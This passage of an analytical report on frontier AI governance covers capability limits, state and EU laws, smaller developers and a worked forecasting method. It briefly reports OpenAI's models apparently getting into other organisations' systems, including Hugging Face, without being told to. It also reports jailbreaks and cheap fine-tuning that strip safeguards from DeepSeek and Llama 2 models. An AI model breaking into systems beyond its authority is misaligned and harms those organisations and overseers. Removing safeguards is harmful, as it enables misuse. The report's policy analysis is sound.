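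So far, the draft is evidence that Anthropic is trying to influence the law and can get detailed legislation in front of members of Congress, which few members of the public can do. It had not obtained the law it wanted, and after outsiders saw the text, it promised to revise it. The next version will be more informative than that promise, particularly if it gives the government more power to act on uncertain evidence.

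### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

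The proposal needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words of a passage the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is:

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to 1/4 lowers the perplexity to 4, so a lower number means better prediction. Developers could agree not to let a model's perplexity on a set of passages fall below a certain number until they had shown that their safeguards worked.

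Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with other developers, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that a limit would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI had paused in August. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so the model could become more dangerous while staying within the limit.

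Kaplan works for Anthropic, a competitor that might prefer a measure that suits its own models. But other researchers can check his argument by comparing models' perplexity with their performance on difficult tasks. He also published figures, which makes the proposal easier to test than if he had only expressed support.

A limit on capability would restrict OpenAI more than most developers, because the companies with the strongest models would reach it first and weaker developers could catch up. A fixed compliance cost has the opposite effect, since it weighs more on smaller developers. But the work needed to pass the limit could also put smaller developers at a disadvantage, because a company with thousands of staff can prepare a detailed safety case more easily than a start-up. The effect on competition would depend on how demanding that work was and whether developers below the limit had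 to do it.

The main weakness of an agreement among developers is enforcement. It would be a voluntary code unless they accepted outside measurement and a real penalty for exceeding the limit. They would also need a way to include rivals that refused to sign, since all the leading developers have already allowed themselves more freedom when competitors don't hold back.

Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that agree to hold back their products may be illegally restricting supply. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that AI developers were already discussing antitrust law in Washington before OpenAI announced its proposal. If Congress gave them an exemption, its terms would be a good test for capture. An exemption could serve the public if it covered only safety limits and outsiders measured compliance. A general permission to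 coordinate would let the largest developers protect their position without making anyone safer.

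## What to expect of smaller AI developers

An agreement among the largest AI developers would not bind the smaller ones. Some of these are trying to catch up with OpenAI, while others give their models away or sell chatbot companions. Because small developers differ in what they could lose and who their customers are, size alone is a poor predictor of how careful they will be.

### A fast-growing rival: xAI

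xAI earns far less from AI than the leaders but trains models on a similar scale. Its Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Late that year xAI's AI revenue was running at about a fiftieth of OpenAI's, so $10m of testing would have cost it 2.5% of revenue, compared with 0.05% for OpenAI. A challenger also has more customers to win by releasing early than to lose by releasing a flawed model. Elon Musk's fame brings xAI constant attention, but many of its customers are individuals, who rarely ask about safety tests before they subscribe.

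In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months, but it didn't publish one until August. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, and published the report about six weeks later. xAI had raised billions of dollars by then, so haste explains the delays better than lack of money does.

SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, has far more to lose than xAI did. But if xAI remains a separate subsidiary, a court might be able to take only what SpaceX has put into it. The merger has at least brought xAI under a new voluntary promise. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX is one of six companies that agreed with the White House to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. The auditors have no deadline for finishing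 their work. But the Future of Life Institute has doubts about xAI's safety team, so even forming a real one would be a visible change.

### An open-weight developer: DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lets anyone download its models. It earns nothing from most of the people who run them, can't see what they do and can't withdraw a model once they have downloaded it. A victim abroad would struggle to trace a harm to DeepSeek and would find it even harder to collect damages. Thorough testing costs DeepSeek as much as it costs a rival, but DeepSeek has less revenue per user to pay for it. Businesses that run the models themselves can add their own filters, which gives DeepSeek less reason to build good ones.

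In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, and it tested downloaded copies, which leave out any filters in DeepSeek's own app. But the gap is large, and other researchers can repeat the tests because the weights are public.

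### A maker of companion apps: Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters and had about 20 million monthly users in 2025. Its income depends on users coming back, so it can lose money when a safeguard ends a harmful conversation. Users attached to a character may not want the safeguard either. The company needs age checks and moderation, which cost more as the number of users grows, but it doesn't need to test as thoroughly as OpenAI does whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. A few large court awards against the company could exceed what it owns.

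In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued in October, and the company announced new protections for minors at about the same time. More lawsuits and a federal inquiry followed. In November 2025 the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle several families' cases. It said under-18s were less than 10% of its users, so the ban probably cost it a modest share of its business. Character.AI had been popular with teenagers for years before it acted, which suggests that lawsuits and publicity mattered more than growth.

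### A small firm founded for safety: Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company planned to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything. By April 2025 investors valued it at $32bn, although it had only about 20 staff.

The company has no customers, so it has no product deadlines, and it can afford expensive tests. But it also has no sales to lose and no users to find small failures before large ones happen. Its founder is famous, but outsiders can see almost none of its work. By the end of 2025 it had released no model and published no safety framework, so how careful it was depended mostly on its leaders.

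Those leaders can change their minds. In November 2025 Sutskever said in an interview that he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. Gradual release may be safer than a single release at the end, but it would also give his company customers and competitors. Its investors will presumably want a return at some point too.

### What the laws require

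Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, now have laws on the most capable models (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)). Illinois uses the same thresholds as the other two, according to Maldonado. The EU's AI Act covers many more models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
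| Models covered | Above 10^26 training operations | Above 10^26 training operations | All general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500m a year | $500m a year | None |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Largest fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

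California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires every developer that trains a model above the computing threshold to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model it releases, such as its intended uses. These developers must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or punish safety staff who report them. Only developers with revenue above $500m in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

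The fines apply only to these large developers. A smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law, but the penalties section doesn't cover it. California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that such companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

The revenue of companies under common control counts towards the $500m threshold. xAI's AI sales alone might have left it below the threshold in 2025, but SpaceX's revenue puts it far above. Safe Superintelligence would stay below as long as it sells nothing, however powerful its models become. It would not have to publish the basic reports either, because those are due only when a developer releases a model.

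New York at first defined large developers by their computing, then adopted California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also requires large developers to file an ownership statement every two years and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. A state office will therefore depend partly on the companies it oversees for its budget, rather than entirely on legislators.

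The EU's fines can take a larger share of turnover from small developers than from large ones. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models, order corrections and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini (2026)). The maximum fine is €15m for developers with a turnover of up to €500m, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. A developer with a turnover of €100m could therefore be fined up to 15% of it. The Commission could impose much less, and it sent its first formal requests for information only on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), so the best-known targets so far are large developers.

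The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission and keep the model safe and secure. The developer can contest this presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It can also sign a voluntary code of practice, which explains how to meet the duties and reduces the paperwork. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must say who oversees, owns and monitors risks and who checks that these arrangements work, and must give those people enough money, staff and computing power. At a company of 30 people, one person may have to do several of these jobs, which makes an independent check difficult.

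### Just below and just above $500m

Suppose two developers have each trained a model above California's computing threshold. In 2026 one earns $490m and the other $510m. In 2027 only the second has to publish a safety framework, and only the second can be fined, even though their models may be equally dangerous.

If the extra duties cost $5m a year and a developer keeps 20% of any extra revenue as profit, growing from $490m to $510m adds $4m in profit and $5m in costs, so the developer would be $1m better off staying at $490m. But it breaks even at $515m, and a developer that doubles its revenue every year would get there from $490m in less than four weeks. Few fast-growing companies would hold back sales to avoid the extra duties.

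The delay built into the test matters more. A developer that earns $400m in 2026 and $4bn in 2027 doesn't count as large until January 2028, so it would have its fastest year of growth under the lighter rules. Silicon Valley Bank similarly outgrew the Federal Reserve's schedule for stress-testing it.

### Rules for companies, models and uses

A law can apply to companies of a certain size, models above a certain threshold, or particular uses of AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for starting with the company. It suggests covering developers that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. Unlike a revenue test, this would cover a company with large costs and no sales, such as Safe Superintelligence.

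Their main objection to model thresholds is that training compute is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models also do better when given more computing time to answer a question, which the training total doesn't include. The total is also hard to define, because a regulator would have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data.

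DeepSeek shows how much a model threshold can miss. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) times the number of tokens in its training data. For DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, that gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise used the government's tests of DeepSeek to argue that a model below California's threshold can still be risky. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold will also cover a growing number of ordinary models. Maldonado cites a projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. He proposes a definition based on what models can do, which officials would update regularly.

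Ball and Ramakrishnan object that rules on use burden every business that adopts AI and may miss dangers that arise before anybody uses a model. This objection is convincing for loss of control during training, but much less so for companion apps, where the harm comes from the way the product works. A separate California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators of any size to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and lets injured users sue. That law covers Character.AI, while SB 53 almost certainly doesn't.

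A company-based rule can also miss capable models, because a developer that spends little can build on published work or train its model on a stronger model's answers. It is probably best to use spending to decide which companies regulators inspect, test capable models from anyone else, and leave ordinary harms to rules on use. Congress is considering something closer to this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one bill that would require approval before an advanced model is released and another that would put government testers inside AI companies. Neither has passed, and most of the second would take effect only 18 months after passage.

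### Borrowing safety from others

Small developers can use safeguards that others have built. Since 2023 Meta has given away Llama Guard, a model that checks users' requests and a chatbot's answers, and in 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free toolkit for testing models. Shared tools remove much of the work of designing a test, but someone still has to run it, understand the result and be able to delay a release. Tests also work best for dangers that their designers had in mind. A test made up of single dangerous requests would do little to detect a companion chatbot that encourages a user's despair over several months.

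Cloud companies can add safeguards too. When Microsoft began to offer DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, it switched on its own content filters by default, though customers could opt out. A cloud company can also refuse to serve a careless customer, as Amazon did in 2021 when it stopped hosting the social network Parler over violent posts. But the company loses revenue when it refuses a customer, and it can't cut off a developer with its own data centres or someone running a downloaded model.

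AI may make safety rules cheaper to follow. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI systems to test models, write the required reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. They propose that some rules take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. This approach would address the complaint that regulation favours large firms.

Suppose compliance costs $10m a year, and AI can do 80% of the work at a tenth of the price. The cost then falls to $2.8m. For a developer with $50m in revenue, this cuts compliance from 20% of revenue to 5.6%, which could decide whether it survives. A developer with $10bn in revenue saves the same $7.2m, but that is less than 0.1% of its revenue.

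O'Keefe and Frazier accept that some costs will remain. Paperwork is easier to automate than the redesign of an unsafe product, but the redesign is usually what prevents harm. A developer that used its own model to check that same model could also miss faults, because the checker would share them. And if a rule can take effect only once compliance is cheap, a model may gain a dangerous ability before then.

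### Gaining from larger rivals' restraint

Business that large developers turn away can matter a lot to a small one. Suppose large developers refuse requests worth $500m a year, and one competitor picks up a quarter of this, or $125m. That would raise revenue by 0.6% for a developer with $20bn in annual revenue and by 31% for one with $400m.

xAI has pursued this kind of business. In the summer of 2025 it introduced a flirtatious animated companion and a "spicy" setting for making images and videos, while OpenAI and Google blocked most sexual content. It is unclear how much xAI earned from these features. After users made sexual images of real people with Grok, regulators in several countries opened investigations in January 2026, and xAI restricted what the tool could do. On December 2 an EU ban took effect on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent (1848's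 *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). A small developer can therefore profit from others' restraint for a while, but the same behaviour attracts regulators.

Small developers gain less than large ones when a competitor ahead of them pauses. OpenAI's 11-day pause in the autumn of 2026 would have closed most of the gap for a rival two weeks behind but only 6% of it for a rival six months behind, and the close rivals are mostly large companies. A small developer could still do damage indirectly, because a reckless release could trigger the clause that lets OpenAI relax its own safeguards.

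### The dispute over open weights

Mistral, the French open-weight developer, argues that outside scrutiny and less concentrated power are safeguards in themselves. Anyone can test a downloaded model for as long as they like and publish what they find, whereas outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic need the company's permission and must accept some redactions. A hospital with its own copy can't lose access overnight the way Anthropic's customers did under the export controls of June 2026.

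These are real benefits, but examining the weights reveals little about how the developer chose its training data or whether it ignored warnings from staff. Finding a flaw also doesn't repair the copies people have already downloaded. Having more developers leaves each with less power, but it also makes it more likely that at least one will be careless. If every developer has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one accident is about 5% with five developers and 18% with 20.

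The main objection is that users can remove a released model's safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on extra training for the largest chat version of Meta's Llama 2, after which it refused only about 1% of harmful requests. Closed models can also be cheap to misuse, as FAR.AI's tests of Grok and Gemini showed. But xAI and Google can repair their models' safeguards and block the attacker's account, while Meta can do neither for a copy on somebody else's computer.

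A developer can instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and the UK's AI Security Institute removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of several small models. The models kept their other abilities and still lacked the removed knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on that subject, though they could use dangerous information that a user supplied. This would probably work less well for hacking, because a model that can find and fix flaws in software has much of the skill needed to exploit them.

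## How to forecast one developer's safety practices

A customer, investor or regulator usually has to judge one developer, and a forecast for one developer based on industry-wide evidence is very uncertain. Forecasting one result at a time helps. The two developers below are invented, and the probabilities given for them are judgments guided, but not determined, by the evidence.

Alder sells access to closed models. On January 1, 2027, it has 1,000 staff, 60 of them in safety, and yearly revenue of $1bn. By December 31, 2028, its staff and revenue will have grown fivefold. Its founder controls most of the votes, and two rivals have models about as good as Alder's.

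Finch gives away open-weight models. It has 80 staff, four of them in safety, and will grow to 100. It has yearly revenue of $30m and $300m in the bank. Its two founders hold every board seat. Its models are about a year behind the best, but it trains them with slightly more than 10^26 operations, so California's SB 53 applies to it. Both companies have made a pause commitment.

### Choosing results that outsiders can check

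"Will Alder be careful?" is too vague to forecast. The companies' own promises may not be much better. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and found commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. A forecaster needs more exact questions, with a date for the answer. These four cover 2027 and 2028:

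- **Reports:** Did the developer publish every report that SB 53 requires on time? According to DLA Piper (2025), a report on a new model is due by the time of release. A large developer must also review its safety framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.
- **Pause commitment:** Did the developer obey its commitment throughout, and is the wording at least as strict at the end as at the start?
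- **Safety staff:** Is their share of all staff at least as high at the end, using the same definition of safety staff?
- **Serious incident:** Did the developer avoid any publicly confirmed case of its model getting into another organisation's systems without anyone telling it to?

A forecast can depend on how it defines an incident. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack of July 2026. A forecaster who relied on the law's definition would have left out the best-known incident of the year.

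Naming a judge in advance also helps settle disputes that would otherwise be hard to resolve, such as the one Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI promised in its framework to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. A watchdog, the Midas Project, alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times by releasing models without these tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied, and it did publish assessments under a different framework. For Alder and Finch, a report counts as published unless a regulator or court finds by the end date that it was missing or inadequate.

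### Starting probabilities

Drug companies' trial reporting is a good comparison for the question about reports because both involve filing documents by a legal deadline. Large drug companies were much better at meeting that deadline than smaller ones. An AI developer has an easier task because it chooses its own release dates. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) appeared 13 days before the law took effect.

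Suppose each document has a 95% chance of being on time at Alder and an 80% chance at Finch. Alder has eight documents due over the two years and Finch has three. If the deadlines were independent, Alder would have a 66% chance of meeting all of its deadlines (0.95^8) and Finch would have a 51% chance (0.8^3). But a company that meets one deadline is more likely to meet the next, so 70% for Alder and 55% for Finch are reasonable starting points.

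AI developers' own records are a better guide to whether a developer will keep its pause commitment than records from other industries, where firms rarely promise to stop their main work. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that four leading developers had all weakened their pause commitments by mid-2026. A common rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which puts the chance of keeping the commitment at one in six, or 17%. That is probably too low, because the four developers were competing with one another and so are not independent cases, and because Anthropic kept its original promise for 29 months before changing it. A starting probability of 30% allows for both. It shouldn't be much higher, because developers can revise their commitments on their own and, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues, each one that weakens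 its standards gives the others a commercial reason to follow.

There is little evidence on safety staff, so the 45% estimate for a developer of steady size is little more than a guess. The share of OpenAI's staff working on long-term safety roughly halved in less than a year, while Facebook's safety workforce grew faster than its revenue after a scandal and more slowly later.

At least three of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index have disclosed that their models reached real organisations' systems. If a third of developers have such an incident each year, the chance of avoiding one for two years is (2/3)², or about 44%. The true rate may be higher because some incidents go unnoticed. Ziosi and colleagues also expect incidents to become more frequent as models improve (*Trust but Verify*, 2026). The starting probability is 45%.

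### Adjusting the forecast for Alder

An adjustment should reflect only how a company differs from the companies used to set the starting probability. For example, the four developers that weakened their pause commitments already faced strong competition, so Alder's close rivals are no reason to lower that forecast again. The adjustments below are in percentage points.

| Alder | Reports on time | Pause commitment kept | Safety staff's share held | No serious incident |
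|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 70% | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| Assets against possible harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| Speed of growth | −5 | −5 | −25 | −10 |
| Enforcement | +10 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Competition | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Who can overrule management | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Forecast** | **75%** | **25%** | **15%** | **35%** |
| Reasonable range | 55–90% | 10–45% | 5–35% | 15–60% |

The range shows how far another careful person's forecast might differ.

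Growth matters most for the share of Alder's staff who work on safety. To keep that share at 6%, Alder needs 300 safety staff by the end of 2028, so 240 of its next 4,000 hires have to work on safety. Rivals will try to hire the same people. Growth also makes an incident more likely, because Alder's models will do far more work and many of its staff will be new. The closest parallel from another industry is banking, where faster-growing banks had higher operational losses per dollar of assets.

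A fine of up to $1m would hardly affect Alder, but a missed report would be difficult to hide. Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Enforcement does less to hold Alder to its pause commitment, because California lets Alder rewrite its framework.

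Alder has assets to lose, which gives it a reason to prevent incidents whose damages it could pay. Those assets give it almost no extra reason to pause, because a pause is meant to prevent catastrophes that could cost far more than Alder owns. Nobody can overrule its founder if he decides that the commitment has become too expensive. OpenAI has a safety committee and Anthropic has a trust with some power over its board, but both companies still weakened their commitments.

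### Adjusting the forecast for Finch

| Finch | Reports on time | Pause commitment kept | Safety staff's share held | No serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 55% | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| Assets against possible harm | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Speed of growth | 0 | +5 | −5 | +10 |
| Enforcement | −10 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Competition | −5 | +15 | −5 | 0 |
| Who can overrule management | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
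| Difficulty of tracing incidents | 0 | 0 | 0 | +25 |
| **Forecast** | **40%** | **35%** | **35%** | **75%** |
| Reasonable range | 20–65% | 10–60% | 15–60% | 50–90% |

Finch earns too little to risk California's fines, and it has no legal duty to follow its voluntary safety framework.

The forecast includes 15 points for competition because Finch is a year behind, so other companies will probably release equally capable models first. Finch may therefore never have to consider a pause, which gives it little reason to rewrite the commitment. If one of its models did reach the danger level, the chance that Finch would hold it back might be only 15%. Its next model is its only product, and drug start-ups with only one product tended to continue with weak drugs.

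Finch needs one more safety employee to keep the share at 5%, but one departure would shrink its safety team by a quarter. That makes Finch's forecast less certain than Alder's, even though Finch is growing much more slowly.

The 75% chance that Finch avoids a confirmed incident is misleading as a measure of care. Finch has a 50% chance of an incident, but incidents involving downloaded copies are hard to trace. If outsiders can link only half of them to Finch, the chance of a confirmed incident is 25%.

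The four forecasts average 38% for Alder and 46% for Finch. Finch looks better mainly because its incidents are hard to trace. The average also hides how much Alder's forecasts differ. Alder gets 75% for reports, which a small department can handle, but only 15% for safety staff, which no law requires it to expand as fast as the rest of the company.

### What would change these forecasts

Forecasters should write down in advance which observations would change their forecasts, and by roughly how much. Otherwise they can easily explain away bad news about a company they like. If Alder reaches 2,000 staff with fewer than 120 in safety, the share of its staff working on safety is already falling, and the 15% forecast should drop to perhaps 5%. If a close rival releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, Alder's chance of keeping its pause commitment might fall from 25% to 15%.

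The law could also change. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If the state extended its fines to smaller developers, Finch's chance of publishing every report on time might rise from 40% to 55%.

A forecast should change less when a developer makes a promise than when the developer keeps it. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the resulting pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot but thought it fell short of the pledge. The pilot still gives evaluators some useful rights. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)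 says six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and can publicly explain the limits on their work.

### Updating a forecast with Bayes' rule

Suppose that in June 2027 Alder signs a contract that lets an outside evaluator publish its findings without Alder's consent. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that Alder will keep its pause commitment:

P(keeps | signs) = P(signs | keeps) × P(keeps) / P(signs)

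The probability before the news is 25%. The forecaster then has to judge how likely a developer would be to sign such a contract by June, for example 40% if it will keep its commitment and 20% if it will weaken it.

Out of 100 developers like Alder, 25 will keep the commitment, and 10 of them sign (40% of 25). The other 75 will weaken it, and 15 of them sign (20% of 75). So 25 developers sign altogether, and 10 of those keep the commitment:

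0.40 × 0.25 / (0.40 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.75) = 0.10 / 0.25 = 40%

The forecast rises from 25% to 40% because the contract is twice as likely from a developer that will keep its commitment as from one that won't. That ratio may be too high. Anthropic gave METR similar rights eight months after dropping its unconditional pause commitment, so a developer can welcome scrutiny without binding itself to pause. If the contract were only 1.2 times as likely, the forecast would rise to 29%.

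The terms on redaction should affect the choice of ratio. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted an earlier METR review of its August risk report, but made no redactions. In November, Anthropic removed much of the key evidence, though METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the missing parts. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, then declined to give a parliamentary committee the unredacted report and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

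Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and publish detailed reports at least every three months, and that developers have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. A ratio of two would be easier to defend if Alder's contract met those conditions, but 1.2 would be closer to right if Alder could remove anything it considered confidential.

Each of the other forecasts needs its own update. The contract might lower Alder's chance of a clean incident record, because the evaluator could find and publish incidents that Alder would have missed.

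### Scoring the forecasts

At the end of 2028, the forecaster can compare the probabilities with what happened. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a way to do this in 1950. For yes-or-no questions, the version most people now use is:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

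Suppose Alder publishes its reports on time and avoids a serious incident, but weakens its pause commitment and lets the safety staff's share fall. Its original forecasts then score:

[(0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² + (0.15 − 0)² + (0.35 − 1)²] / 4 = 0.57 / 4 ≈ 0.143

Most of the penalty comes from the 35% forecast for avoiding an incident. That forecast may still have been reasonable, since events with a 35% chance happen fairly often.

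Forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes that a result has a 75% chance expects a score of 0.188 from saying 75%, and a worse score of 0.25 from exaggerating to 100%. The score also needs to be compared with a baseline. In Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), ten rain forecasts scored 0.19, while giving the actual frequency of rain, 30%, every time would have scored 0.42. Those two figures are on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2 because it counts the errors for both "rain" and "no rain".

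The same kind of comparison can test whether growth helps with forecasting. Without the growth adjustments, Alder's forecasts would have been 80%, 30%, 40% and 45%, and would have scored 0.148. The adjusted forecasts did slightly better, but with only four results from one company, a difference that small could easily be chance. A clear and repeated advantage on the same questions for 50 developers, including any that close or are sold, would be good evidence that growth helps to predict safety practices.
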